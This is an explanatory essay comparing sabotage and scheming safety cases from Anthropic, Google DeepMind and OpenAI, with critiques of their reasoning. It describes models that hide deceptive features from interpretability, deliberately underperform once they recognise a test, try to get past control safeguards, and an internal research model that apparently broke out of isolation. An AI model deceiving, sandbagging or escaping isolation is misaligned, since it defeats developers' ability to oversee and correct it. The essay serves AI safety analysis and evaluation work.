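In 2024, before any developer had published a full safety case about sabotage, Roger Grosse sketched three possible ones on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog. The sketches concerned future models capable enough to deceive their developers or undermine their work. One relied on interpretability, another on control, and the third on the model's incentives during training.

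The interpretability sketch is about the deployed model itself. The developer would look for features in the model's activations that indicate deceptive reasoning and, if none appeared, would argue that the model was not planning sabotage. To test the method, one team would train a misaligned model to misbehave in a particular situation while avoiding detection, and another team would try to catch it. The evidence from other models would therefore concern how well the method works, not whether the deployed model is safe.

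A model that could control its own activations might hide the telltale features. The sketch assumes that a model could not learn this without some training signal. Grosse acknowledged that a real safety case would have to justify that assumption, and that it was not yet clear how. He also said that none of the three sketches fully addressed the risk of sabotage.

The control sketch raises an a fortiori question about the test conditions rather than the model. In a control evaluation, the model tries to get past the safeguards in staged situations. These situations don't have to look real if the model tries its hardest and attacking is at least as easy in them as in actual use. The sketch still called for situations the model could not distinguish from real ones, which guards against a model that recognises a test and deliberately attacks poorly.

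Anthropic has since published sabotage risk reports on deployed models. A pilot report in 2025 focused on Claude Opus 4, and a report on Claude Opus 4.6 followed in 2026. Both concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed both reports.

Most of the evidence in each report concerns the model it is about, and experience with earlier Claude models provides background. This is a reasonable use of a track record, because a new model is less likely to commit sabotage if several models with similar training have served many users without any sign of it. But the record reveals only flaws that would have come to light, and similar training does not guarantee similar behaviour, as Apollo Research's comparison of the early and released versions of Opus 4 showed.

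### Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google DeepMind tested Gemini 2.5 Pro itself to argue that the model could not scheme effectively. But according to the model card, if a model stays below an "alert threshold" for a dangerous capability, Google DeepMind assumes that models it develops before the next regular round of testing will not reach the critical level either.

This reverses the a fortiori argument, because the tested model is probably weaker than the models it represents. The gap between the alert threshold and the critical level must be large enough to cover any progress between tests. Suppose the alert threshold is 40 points, the critical level is 60, and the tested model scores 38. The rule is safe if later models gain 10 points before the next test, but if they gain 25, one of them will reach 63 without anyone noticing.

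*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* raises the related concern that developers are working to give models many of the abilities that the safety case assumes they lack. For example, situational awareness, a model's understanding of its own circumstances, makes the model more useful, but Google DeepMind also considers it one of the two abilities necessary for harmful scheming. The reviewers recommend that a safety case explain what observations would invalidate it. The EU code similarly requires companies to describe the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would no longer hold.

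The review took six people about four person-months. They judged that the tests gave moderate support to narrow claims, such as that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably show the stealth of a human expert on these tasks. They found only weak support for the more important claim, which was about what the model could do in actual use. It was difficult to infer this from the test results, even though the same model was tested and deployed.

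This difficulty arose partly because nobody outside the company knew what "internal deployment" meant in the case. It could refer to use by a few research teams or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, including those who work on Search, Android and Gmail. The reviewers also could not tell whether the case was used in the decision to deploy Gemini 2.5 Pro or was only a research exercise.

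The safety case also applied an assumption about people to AI. Google DeepMind argued that employees under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would need the stealth of a top human expert to do so. The reviewers cited two accidents as counterexamples. In 2012, a faulty software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. Neither accident involved stealth, so a model with access to a similarly sensitive system might not need stealth to cause severe harm either.

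The reviewers conclude that behavioural tests of a black box cannot by themselves support such a high-stakes decision. They praise the case as unusually explicit compared with most public justifications for deploying a frontier model, and this openness allowed them to find the gaps.

### OpenAI's three stages

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes a process for moving a model from research to staff use and then to the public. OpenAI has made safety cases part of its approach, though in September it said it was still working towards them.

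According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, a safety review assesses both the model and its safeguards before the model moves to the next stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. When staff begin to use the model for ordinary work, it can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code, so OpenAI relies more on the model's own behaviour. OpenAI adds further tests at public release, and outside organisations test the most capable models.

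The evidence at each stage comes from the model that is advancing or from an earlier version of it. The environment changes most between stages, and a model that behaved well without internet access may behave differently with it. Before a public release, OpenAI reviews the alerts that its monitoring raised during staff use. These alerts are useful for finding problems to investigate, but a lack of alerts is weak evidence about users who are trying to cause harm, because staff who use a model for programming are unlikely to try the things that a criminal would.

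One of OpenAI's tests reuses old material but avoids most of these problems. Before staff can use a new model in their ordinary work, the company replays records of earlier sessions with Codex, its programming assistant, and measures how the new model tends to behave. Because the test measures the new model's own behaviour, it doesn't rely on conclusions about an older model. It does assume that the old sessions resemble the situations the new model will encounter, which is less certain if the new model attempts longer or more ambitious tasks.

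The July incident involving Hugging Face shows how evidence from one model can change the treatment of others. According to 日本時事新聞, the main model involved was an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. Its behaviour showed that the isolation, which also protected other models, could fail, though it does not prove that any released model would break out. OpenAI responded by strengthening its general requirements for training, testing and release. That was the right response, because a weakness in shared infrastructure exists regardless of which model exposes it.

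In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. This documentation has to cover a model that does not exist yet, because training will change the weights, so the developer cannot solve the problem by choosing a different model to test. The developer can only inspect the latest checkpoint and estimate how far the next stretch of training will move the model from it. That estimate is safer when there is less training between tests. The developer can also make a control argument by showing that the isolation would hold even if the next checkpoint were much more capable or less well behaved.
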